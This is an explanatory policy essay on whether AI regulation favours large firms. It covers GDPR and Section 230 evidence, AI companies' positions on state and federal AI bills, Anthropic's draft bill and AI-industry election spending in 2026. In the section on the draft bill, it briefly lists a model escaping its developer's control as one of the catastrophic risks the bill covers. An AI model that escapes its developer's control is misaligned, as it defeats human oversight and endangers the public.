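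The results by firm size depend on how one measures size. When Frey and Presidente measured it by number of employees, small firms' profits fell about two percentage points more than large firms' did. When they used total assets, only small firms' profits fell significantly. When they used sales, they found no difference between small and large firms. Large firms are overrepresented in the data, and Frey and Presidente don't claim to have proved that the law caused any of these results.

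Much larger numbers from an earlier draft are still quoted. Citi reported an 8% fall in profits for companies that target the EU, and Tech Monitor reported a fall of 4.6% for large IT firms and about 12% for small ones. Even on the draft's figures, the bigger companies' profits fell, although Frey told Tech Monitor that the law had benefited them at the expense of the smaller ones. The bigger companies would have gained overall only if they later won enough business from weakened rivals, and the published study finds no change in sales for firms of any size.

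### Money for startups

A law can also protect established firms by discouraging investors from funding new ones. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman tested this in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* by comparing venture investments in EU and US startups before and after the law took effect, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 30% for startups less than three years old and 34% for early-stage deals. The decline was larger in the first six months than afterwards, and the data end less than a year after the law took effect.

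Using the United States as the comparison group can also overstate Europe's losses, because the law may lead investors to move deals there from Europe. Suppose that startups in each place close 100 deals a month and investors move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States has 110, so Europe is 18% behind although it has lost only 10% of its deals. Jia, Jin and Wagman got similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

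American investors pulled back more than Europeans. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, extended the data to the end of 2019 and found that EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.6%. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13%, which could be due to chance. Some American investors came back as junior partners in deals that Europeans led.

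This is the best-designed of the GDPR studies, because it has a comparison group that the law affected much less. It shows that a broad law can make it harder to start a company. It doesn't show that Google or Facebook gained, because most young companies would never have competed with them.

### Did European innovation fall?

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) argue that fears about European regulation go far beyond the evidence. They used 4.7 million patent applications to test the effects of the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. EU patenting in the relevant technologies rose after all three. Research spending also rose as a share of the economy, and the EU fell behind the United States gradually, with no sudden change when a law was introduced. In a separate analysis of 33 countries, strict regulation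 explained about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. Industry mix, public funding and fragmented capital markets explained much more.

For the GDPR, the result depends on which patents one counts.

| Growth in privacy-technology patents, 2015–17 to 2019–22 | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All patents | +22.6% | +47.4% |
| "High-quality" patents only | +70.9% | +44.2% |

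A patent counts as high-quality here if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors come from at least three countries. This favors Europe, where countries are small and close together. A team from France, Belgium and Germany qualifies, while one spread across California, Texas and New York doesn't. This advantage may affect growth rates less than totals, but it makes the reversal less impressive than it looks.

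A bigger problem is that Tomić and Dragičević counted patents in computer security and cryptography, technologies that companies need more under a new privacy law. The GDPR could have increased these inventions while killing off startups that depended on personal data. Frey and Presidente found more patenting of compliance technology alongside lower profits. Tomić and Dragičević's paper is therefore good evidence against the claim that regulation stopped European innovation altogether, but it hardly addresses the narrower claim that rules hurt small firms more than large ones, because it doesn't separate firms by size.

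Its evidence on the AI Act is weaker still. EU patents in core AI technologies grew by 98%, against 79% in the United States, but these figures compare 2016–20 with 2021 alone, when the Act was only a proposal and no company had to comply with it.

### Europe's AI launches and startups so far

Product launches offer more recent evidence. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and measures delays against each model's US release. According to Euronews (2026), at least 11% of the models reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. The web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late.

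The AI Act doesn't seem to have caused much of this delay. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that data-protection law accounted for most of the regulatory delays and that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The UK is a useful comparison because it kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. The gap of four percentage points between the EU and the UK could partly reflect the AI Act, but stricter privacy regulators or the EU's competition rules for large platforms could also explain it. It is too early to judge the Act's full effect, because its duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and the European Commission couldn't fine their developers until a year later.

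Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases, at 26%. It holds a vast amount of personal data from its social networks, which probably exposes it to privacy law more than a lab that sells mainly to businesses. Strict data rules may therefore burden some dominant firms more than their smaller competitors, at least in this market.

Companies also choose when to launch, so a delay is an imperfect measure of a law's burden. The think tank CEPA notes that many European policymakers suspect the companies of holding back products to make a political point. Major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the United States, and Euronews (2025) points out that regulation isn't always the reason. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, says its members suffer because they get frontier models late. If so, a rule that hurts a large American lab also hurts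 small European firms that build on its models, and it creates an opportunity for any local developer that can offer a substitute.

Investment figures can't yet show how the AI Act has affected startups. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that infrastructure companies took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025. Most of that came from a single combination of investor and country, and infrastructure's share among EU members alone was 28%. Very large deals account for about 73% of AI investment worldwide. When a few deals make up most of the total, a rise or fall in that total reveals little about the hundreds of small companies that a law might affect.

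### When light rules came first

The United States took the opposite approach to online speech. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, except in areas such as federal criminal law and copyright. A year earlier, a New York court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress wanted websites to be able to moderate without becoming liable for everything they missed.

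Section 230 is light regulation in that it limits websites' liability. If a false accusation on a website ruins someone's business, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but usually not the website, so the harm is an externality for the website.

Large platforms gain the most money from Section 230 because they carry the most posts, but small ones may need it more. Suppose it costs $500,000 to fight one lawsuit to the end. Two such lawsuits would use up a year's revenue for a forum that takes in $1 million, even if it won both, while Google could easily pay for hundreds. Section 230 lets courts dismiss many such cases early. Light AI rules can likewise benefit a small firm more relative to its size, even when a large firm gains more dollars.

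Economists have no clean way to measure how the benefits of Section 230 were divided. The law covered every American website at once, when the industry barely existed. Google (1998) and Facebook (2004) were founded after it passed, so there are no figures for how they did without it. Europe offers a rough comparison. Since 2000, EU law has protected websites that host illegal material only until they learn of it, and none of the dominant social networks of the 2010s was European. But Europe also had many languages, a fragmented market and far less venture capital (about 0.2% of GDP a year, compared with 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues). Section 230 probably helped American startups grow, and some of them then became dominant, but nobody knows how much of their success was due to the law.

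Congress's narrowing of the protection in 2018 is more informative. It passed a law, known as FOSTA, that exposed websites to liability for facilitating prostitution and sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified-ads site with a small staff, closed its American personal ads within days of the vote because it didn't want to risk its other services. Facebook, which had endorsed the bill, launched a dating service later that year.

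In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, went further and proposed to Congress that platforms should keep their legal protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Facebook had already spent billions of dollars on such systems. He added that the standard could vary with a platform's size, so the proposal looks less like an attempt to drive out small rivals, though a medium-sized competitor might still have struggled to comply. Evidently a company can profit from light rules while it grows and worry less about stricter ones once it is large.

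### How far this carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR covered nearly every company that handled personal data, even a hobbyist with one app, while the American laws on frontier AI cover a handful of developers and use thresholds that exempt most small ones. Legal fees can make a hobbyist give up, but even the hypothetical $50 million compliance cost used earlier would add only about 3% to the $1.5 billion cost of training a leading model. Training costs already keep out most companies that such a rule might exclude, so the falls in new apps and startup deals after the GDPR are a poor guide to what would happen among frontier developers.

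The evidence from earlier digital laws is a better guide to laws on companies that use AI, such as Colorado's law on decisions about jobs and credit, or to a frontier law with a low threshold. Under such laws, thousands of small firms would face the same kind of paperwork as the app developers did.

The GDPR also didn't require companies to get approval before they released a product. Its costs came mainly from new systems, staff and legal uncertainty, so none of these studies can show how a mandatory safety review lasting several months would affect a lab. The effects of Section 230 also can't show what would happen if a law limited a lab's liability, because a language model produces its own text, while a social network passes on what its users write. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that they didn't think it protected such output. The possible harms are also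 different, since a defamatory post usually hurts one person or business, while the frontier laws concern accidents that could kill dozens of people.

The websites that kept Google are probably the best guide to AI, because their choice didn't depend on what compliance cost the vendors. A hospital or bank that buys an AI model also has to worry about its own legal risk. A small developer that the law exempts from safety reports and independent audits would save money, but it could lose these customers to a lab that has both.

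## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

A company's managers know its costs and plans better than outsiders do, so their requests to lawmakers are evidence of which rules they expect to benefit it. The table shows eight firms' positions on nine measures. "Late support" means a firm praised a measure only after lawmakers had settled its text or passed it. A dash means the firm took no widely reported position of its own, though a trade group may have spoken for it.

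| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Nvidia | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Against | Leaned for | Against | – | – | Against | – | Against |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Leaned for | Against | For | For | For | For | – | For |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | – | – |
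| California SB 53 (2025) | Late support | For | – | – | – | Late support | – | Leaned against |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Late support | Late support | – | – | – | – | – | Against |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | For, then disowned its liability shield | Against | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 3261 (2026) | – | For | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315, formerly SB 3261 (2026) | For | For | – | – | – | – | – | Against |
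| Massachusetts AI safeguards (2026) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The platforms usually leave state bills to their trade groups, which explains many of the dashes. Nvidia lobbies mostly about exports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed the Trump administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues recount. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest users of Nvidia's chips, want tighter export controls.

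### From licenses to audits

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. He said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source developers below that level. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

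OpenAI is now somewhere between the two. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for mandatory testing of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. But under this proposal CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

These shifts fit OpenAI's commercial position. In 2023 it was well ahead, so slow licensing would have hurt its competitors more than OpenAI. By 2025 it had close rivals and could lose customers during any wait for a license. The shifts also fit the politics, since Washington was far more hostile to regulation in 2025 than in 2023.

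California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of what the companies would accept. It would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to develop, and a way to shut them down (Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns*, 2024). An outside auditor would also have checked each company every year (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the issue.

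Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state punish a company for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Legislators then narrowed that power and dropped a planned new agency. Dario Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he still worried that the state's power over auditors could bring such enforcement back (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

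SB 53, which replaced the bill Newsom vetoed, requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a federal law. Amodei liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He said that Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors or be accused of doing so. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead, and welcomed the law after he signed it.

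New York's legislature went further and passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026, with the strictest bills failing and those that passed mostly requiring what the industry already did. One explanation is lobbying, and another is that legislators with little technical staff copy practices they know are feasible.

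### The ban on state laws and what came after it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included almost no national requirements to replace those laws, so supporting it came close to asking for no rules at all. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly urged the Senate to pass it. OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws that March.

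Amodei publicly opposed the ban because it would have overridden state rules without giving the public anything in return. But he thought a national disclosure standard could override those rules once Congress had passed one, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because a compromise on a five-year ban had collapsed the day before and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, then voted to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another way to pass it. When that failed too, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up the Justice Department task force against state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states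 with "onerous" ones.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors preemption, concedes that lawsuits can deal with only one law at a time. In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on a lawsuit by a private company, Elon Musk's xAI. The suits may still have influenced Colorado, which replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a version that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

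The effort then moved back to Congress, where Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft with three years of preemption in June 2026 that later became the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

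OpenAI has also sought a single standard through what it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts the common version and overrides the states. The White House told OpenAI it could pursue this in the states despite its own order against unwelcome state laws, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), warned states against "policy creep" beyond disclosure, incident reports and audits, and said he wanted them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. If every state followed this advice, state laws would in effect cap what states require of AI companies, without an act of Congress.

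The main argument for preemption is that companies can't cope with 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast). CCIA president Matt Schruers said at a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that even a three-year freeze is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

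Schruers's argument is stronger for companies that use AI than for those that build frontier models. Most of the 131 laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and OpenAI itself says the California, New York and Illinois laws share common requirements. So far, frontier developers face nearly the same rules in all three states, though each state enforces its own law.

Resisting a federal law may also have hurt the industry. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that each year without one gives states time to pass stronger laws, which safety groups will then refuse to give up. Obernolte had been offering transparency requirements in exchange for preemption. Once Illinois required audits as well, that offer looked too small.

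### OpenAI and the Illinois liability shield

In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of Illinois SB 3444. Under the bill, a frontier developer that published a safety plan would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. These harms included 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon made with AI. The bill had no way to enforce the safety plan, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

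Oddly, a company could have been sued if its carelessness led its model to cause $900 million of property damage, but not if the damage reached $1.1 billion. According to Quartz (2026), the shield also covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing, so smaller developers would have stayed liable.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm without a safety review and a 1% chance with one, and that lawsuits would make the developer pay a tenth of the harm. The developer would then expect to pay $500 million if it skips the review and $100 million if it does the review. The shield removes these payments, so it is worth five times as much to a developer that skips the review, and it removes $400 million of the reward for being careful.

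OpenAI said it supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anthropic backed SB 3261, which required safety and child-protection plans and incident reports, and made developers liable for some harm to children.

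In May OpenAI changed its position. Its representative told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield and had been "silent" on it when testifying for the bill. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the sponsor describing the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", which is hard to reconcile with that account. OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261, which added the third-party audits that New York had dropped.

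OpenAI gave up little by disowning the shield, since experts had already told Munis that the shield bill was unlikely to pass. Its endorsement of audits is better evidence of a real change, because OpenAI would have to pay for them and open its records to an outsider. Even so, the company expected the audits to be manageable. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards, according to Capitol News Illinois. Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network opposed the audit bill outright. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6.

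### The order that Trump dropped

In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign an order on reviewing frontier models before release. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on flights.

The order was mild and ruled out any mandatory license. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release, so that officials and trusted companies could find and repair the software flaws the model might exploit. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the order as about the most modest step the government could put in writing.

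David Sacks had called Trump that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks feared the voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice and that a later president might make it compulsory. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump too. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favored the order.

These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, but if they are right, the companies' different situations help explain why the labs and their challengers split. The White House had already blocked Anthropic, without any published standard for doing so, from giving more companies access to Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Even a 90-day review would have been better for Anthropic than an indefinite hold. Neither Meta nor xAI had a model in that position, so the order could burden them later and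 gave them little relief. Musk's interests were mixed, because his company also rents computers to Anthropic.

The order also drew reasonable objections. At the $50 million a week assumed earlier, a full 90-day wait would cost a lab about $640 million in profit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, which might have been more than CAISI could review. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a secret test for deciding which models count would let officials favor particular companies. They still think having no process would be worse, because the government would then improvise one in a crisis.

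Trump signed the revised order on June 2. Its 30-day window cuts the cost in that example to about $210 million. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the rest of the order nearly identical to the shelved version. The opponents' calls therefore delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the wait, though they had apparently hoped to block it entirely.

### Anthropic's draft bill

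For years Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that this would do little good if less careful competitors kept going. A lab in the prisoner's dilemma would reason the same way, and Anthropic's decision makes a law that binds all labs more important.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The company said Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest rules in the proposal.

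On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft was weaker than the June proposal in several places.

| | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI tests the most capable models before release | Developers test; an independent evaluator reviews the results | Developers test; an independent evaluator reviews the results |
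| Stopping a model | CAISI cannot block a release | An agency can seek a ban or restrictions, possibly only through a court | The Commerce Department must ask a federal judge; other agencies may not act |
| Evaluators | CAISI certifies technical assessors | Possible licensing, pooled funding and random assignment | They register with Commerce; labs may pay them, but not according to the result |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same risks | Congress overrides them only in exchange for a rigorous law, and narrowly | Congress overrides those on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

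Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries before stopping a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the year's known AI incidents had caused nearly that much harm.

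The first critics were people who normally side with Anthropic. In comments collected by thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, objected most to the combination of two provisions. The draft seemed to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, and it made suspension very hard for the federal government. A judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer, and the agency would have to show that nothing else would prevent the catastrophe. Calvin concluded that the public would be less protected than under existing law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft failed the test Anthropic itself had set in June for overriding the states.

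Bullock was less critical of the bill. He thought it was "pretty reasonable" and went further than what other frontier labs had offered, with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. But he objected that it had no licensing for auditors, who would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding audit. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill read like business interests winning out over safety.

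Sacks, by contrast, said that the draft's lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). If the draft kept the June proposal's tests for revenue and spending, it would cover few startups.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on October 18 in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on regulation. The damage threshold came from California law. The draft went beyond earlier proposals by letting a court halt a lab's internal use of a model. Cimino promised to narrow the preemption, reconsider the threshold and find ways to stop labs from seeking out lenient evaluators.

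The reply is plausible as an account of bargaining, but a company that wants a strong law and expects to compromise would normally open by asking for more than it expects to get. Shortly before an election in which Democrats won both chambers, Anthropic opened with less than it had asked for in June.

### Lobbying in Europe

In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and so should not face the heaviest duties of the planned AI Act. In May 2023, days after asking the US Senate to require licenses, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. The contrast hurt his credibility somewhat, but his request and his threat are compatible if he wanted licenses for a few future models and no heavy duties on products already for sale.

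Smaller European developers also wanted light rules. In late 2023 the French lab Mistral and the German lab Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding duties for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments adopted their position. Both labs apparently thought they would lose more from the duties than they would gain if the duties weakened Google or OpenAI.

The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signature is weak evidence that a company likes the rules, because the Act applies whether or not the company signs, and signing makes it easier to satisfy the regulator.

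More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked that month for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. CCIA's European branch also wanted a delay. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, until as late as December 2027 for most systems. Those rules apply mostly to companies that use AI, so the labs would gain from the delay mainly by selling more to those companies.

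### Why a public position can mislead

A company can support a law because complying would require nothing new of it. Anthropic already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law mostly required its competitors to do the same. A company can also wait to support a bill until it has passed. The advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, expressed support for SB 315 only after the Illinois legislature had approved it. Another group funded by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill.

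A company's support for a bill also depends on what its managers think the alternative is, which they seldom say. When OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois, it may have been comparing SB 315 with a stricter bill the following year. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic gives companies another reason to be careful about what they say, since a lab that needs government contracts or export permission may not want to criticize the administration.

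Some managers mean what they say. Amodei, for example, was warning about AI risk before Anthropic existed. Endorsements alone don't show whether a company is sincere, but it is informative when a company asks for something that goes against its interests, or changes its requests when the politics change.

### Do firms want no rules, rules that hurt rivals, or one weak rule?

If the firms wanted no rules, they would have supported the 2025 ban and opposed every proposed rule since. Andreessen Horowitz comes closest to this pattern. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fit it in 2025, though all but Meta then signed the European code. OpenAI and Anthropic did not fit it in 2026, when they endorsed the country's strictest frontier law even though they could have stayed silent and let TechNet oppose it.

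In public, the labs have asked for high thresholds, although low ones would do more to hurt startups. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, Anthropic's framework has a similar cutoff, and OpenAI's blueprint says that rules should not lock in today's industry structure. A threshold could still fall over time, and hospitals or banks may prefer an audited supplier, but neither lab has asked for a law whose direct costs fall mainly on startups.

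Some of the labs' requests, however, could hold back rivals of their own size or rivals abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for tighter export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not passed a recognized safety evaluation, which could shut out foreign open-weight models. Anthropic wants a way to report companies that train cheap copies on its models' output. There are security reasons for each request, but all three would also protect the labs' prices. They are the strongest support for the suspicion that the labs want to raise rivals' costs.

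The wish for one weak national rule explains more of the table than either alternative. It accounts for the trade groups' campaign, OpenAI's reverse federalism and the preemption in Anthropic's draft. "Weak" needs qualifying, though, because between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both came to accept published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, each of which their industry had fought at some point. They have conceded much less on any official's power to stop a model quickly. Anthropic objected to enforcement before harm in 2024 and proposed in 2026 that it go through a judge, and OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI test a model but not block it.

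Large labs also have a financial reason to prefer audits to halts. An audit costs a large lab very little compared with its revenue, while a halt can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in weeks. Anthropic may also be motivated by distrust of the current administration, for which it has good grounds after the 18-day shutdown, as Bullock argues in its defense. But Anthropic's June framework had already described a safeguard for that case, a temporary halt that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The draft bill instead requires a judge's order before a halt can begin.

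## Political spending and studies of industry influence

The companies that want a single weak national rule have not got it so far, and Illinois adopted an audit requirement despite opposition from part of the industry. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the loss of New York's audit requirement and the shorter federal review did favor the industry. But these outcomes can't show how much power the companies have, because Newsom, for example, may have had his own reasons for the veto. The companies' political spending and the research on their influence are more direct evidence.

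### Lobbying and election money

US companies must report every quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which topics they raise, but not how much goes to each topic. For 2024, Meta reported about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and antitrust, so its total doesn't show what it spent on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent more since then. The reports also exclude state-level lobbying and usually omit chief executives' phone calls, such as those that reportedly helped stop President Trump from signing the first version of his order in May 2026.

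AI companies and their backers have put much larger sums into elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that before the 2026 midterms, AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center wants tighter limits on political money.

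| Network | Main funders | Money in the 2026 midterms | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and other AI safety donors | More than $63 million spent | 10 of 17 |
| Meta's groups | Meta | $65 million committed, of which $25 million refunded | – |

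The figures for the first two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. It was published within days of the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First supplied its own total. Meta's figures come from The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, which repeats reporting by the New York Times.

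Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First favors stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Their combined $50 million was less than half of the $116 million they gave to all political causes, mostly Republican ones, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

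Published totals vary because they count different things. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counts $79 million spent by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats by election day. The two main networks' totals add up to $117 million, but they probably also include races for state office, running costs and gifts to other committees. Such gifts are easy to count twice. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out about $52 million by mid-October, $47 million of it to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

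Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network. It barred the group from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), though Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because the network can use Anthropic's money for policy work and save other donors' money for campaigns.

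Of the four platforms, only Meta shows up prominently in these figures. Its groups focused on states considering AI laws or limits on data centers. Companies can also please politicians in other ways. Google, Apple and Nvidia, for example, helped pay for President Trump's new ballroom, and Meta gave $5 million.

### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 in a Manhattan district where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries nationwide.

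Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the legislator who wrote the country's best-known frontier AI law, even though the group's opponents outspent it by nearly two to one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not gain an ally in Congress.

It is hard to say whether the money changed the result. Lasher had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and might have won anyway. If Leading the Future's ads lowered Bores's vote share by three points and Public First's ads raised it by three, both campaigns would have worked, but the vote would have been the same as with no AI money.

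The attack may also have been meant to influence lawmakers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" them into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If so, it had little visible success. In July, Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law, the Massachusetts Senate passed its AI safeguards, and members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. However, there is no way to count any bills that legislators were too intimidated to introduce.

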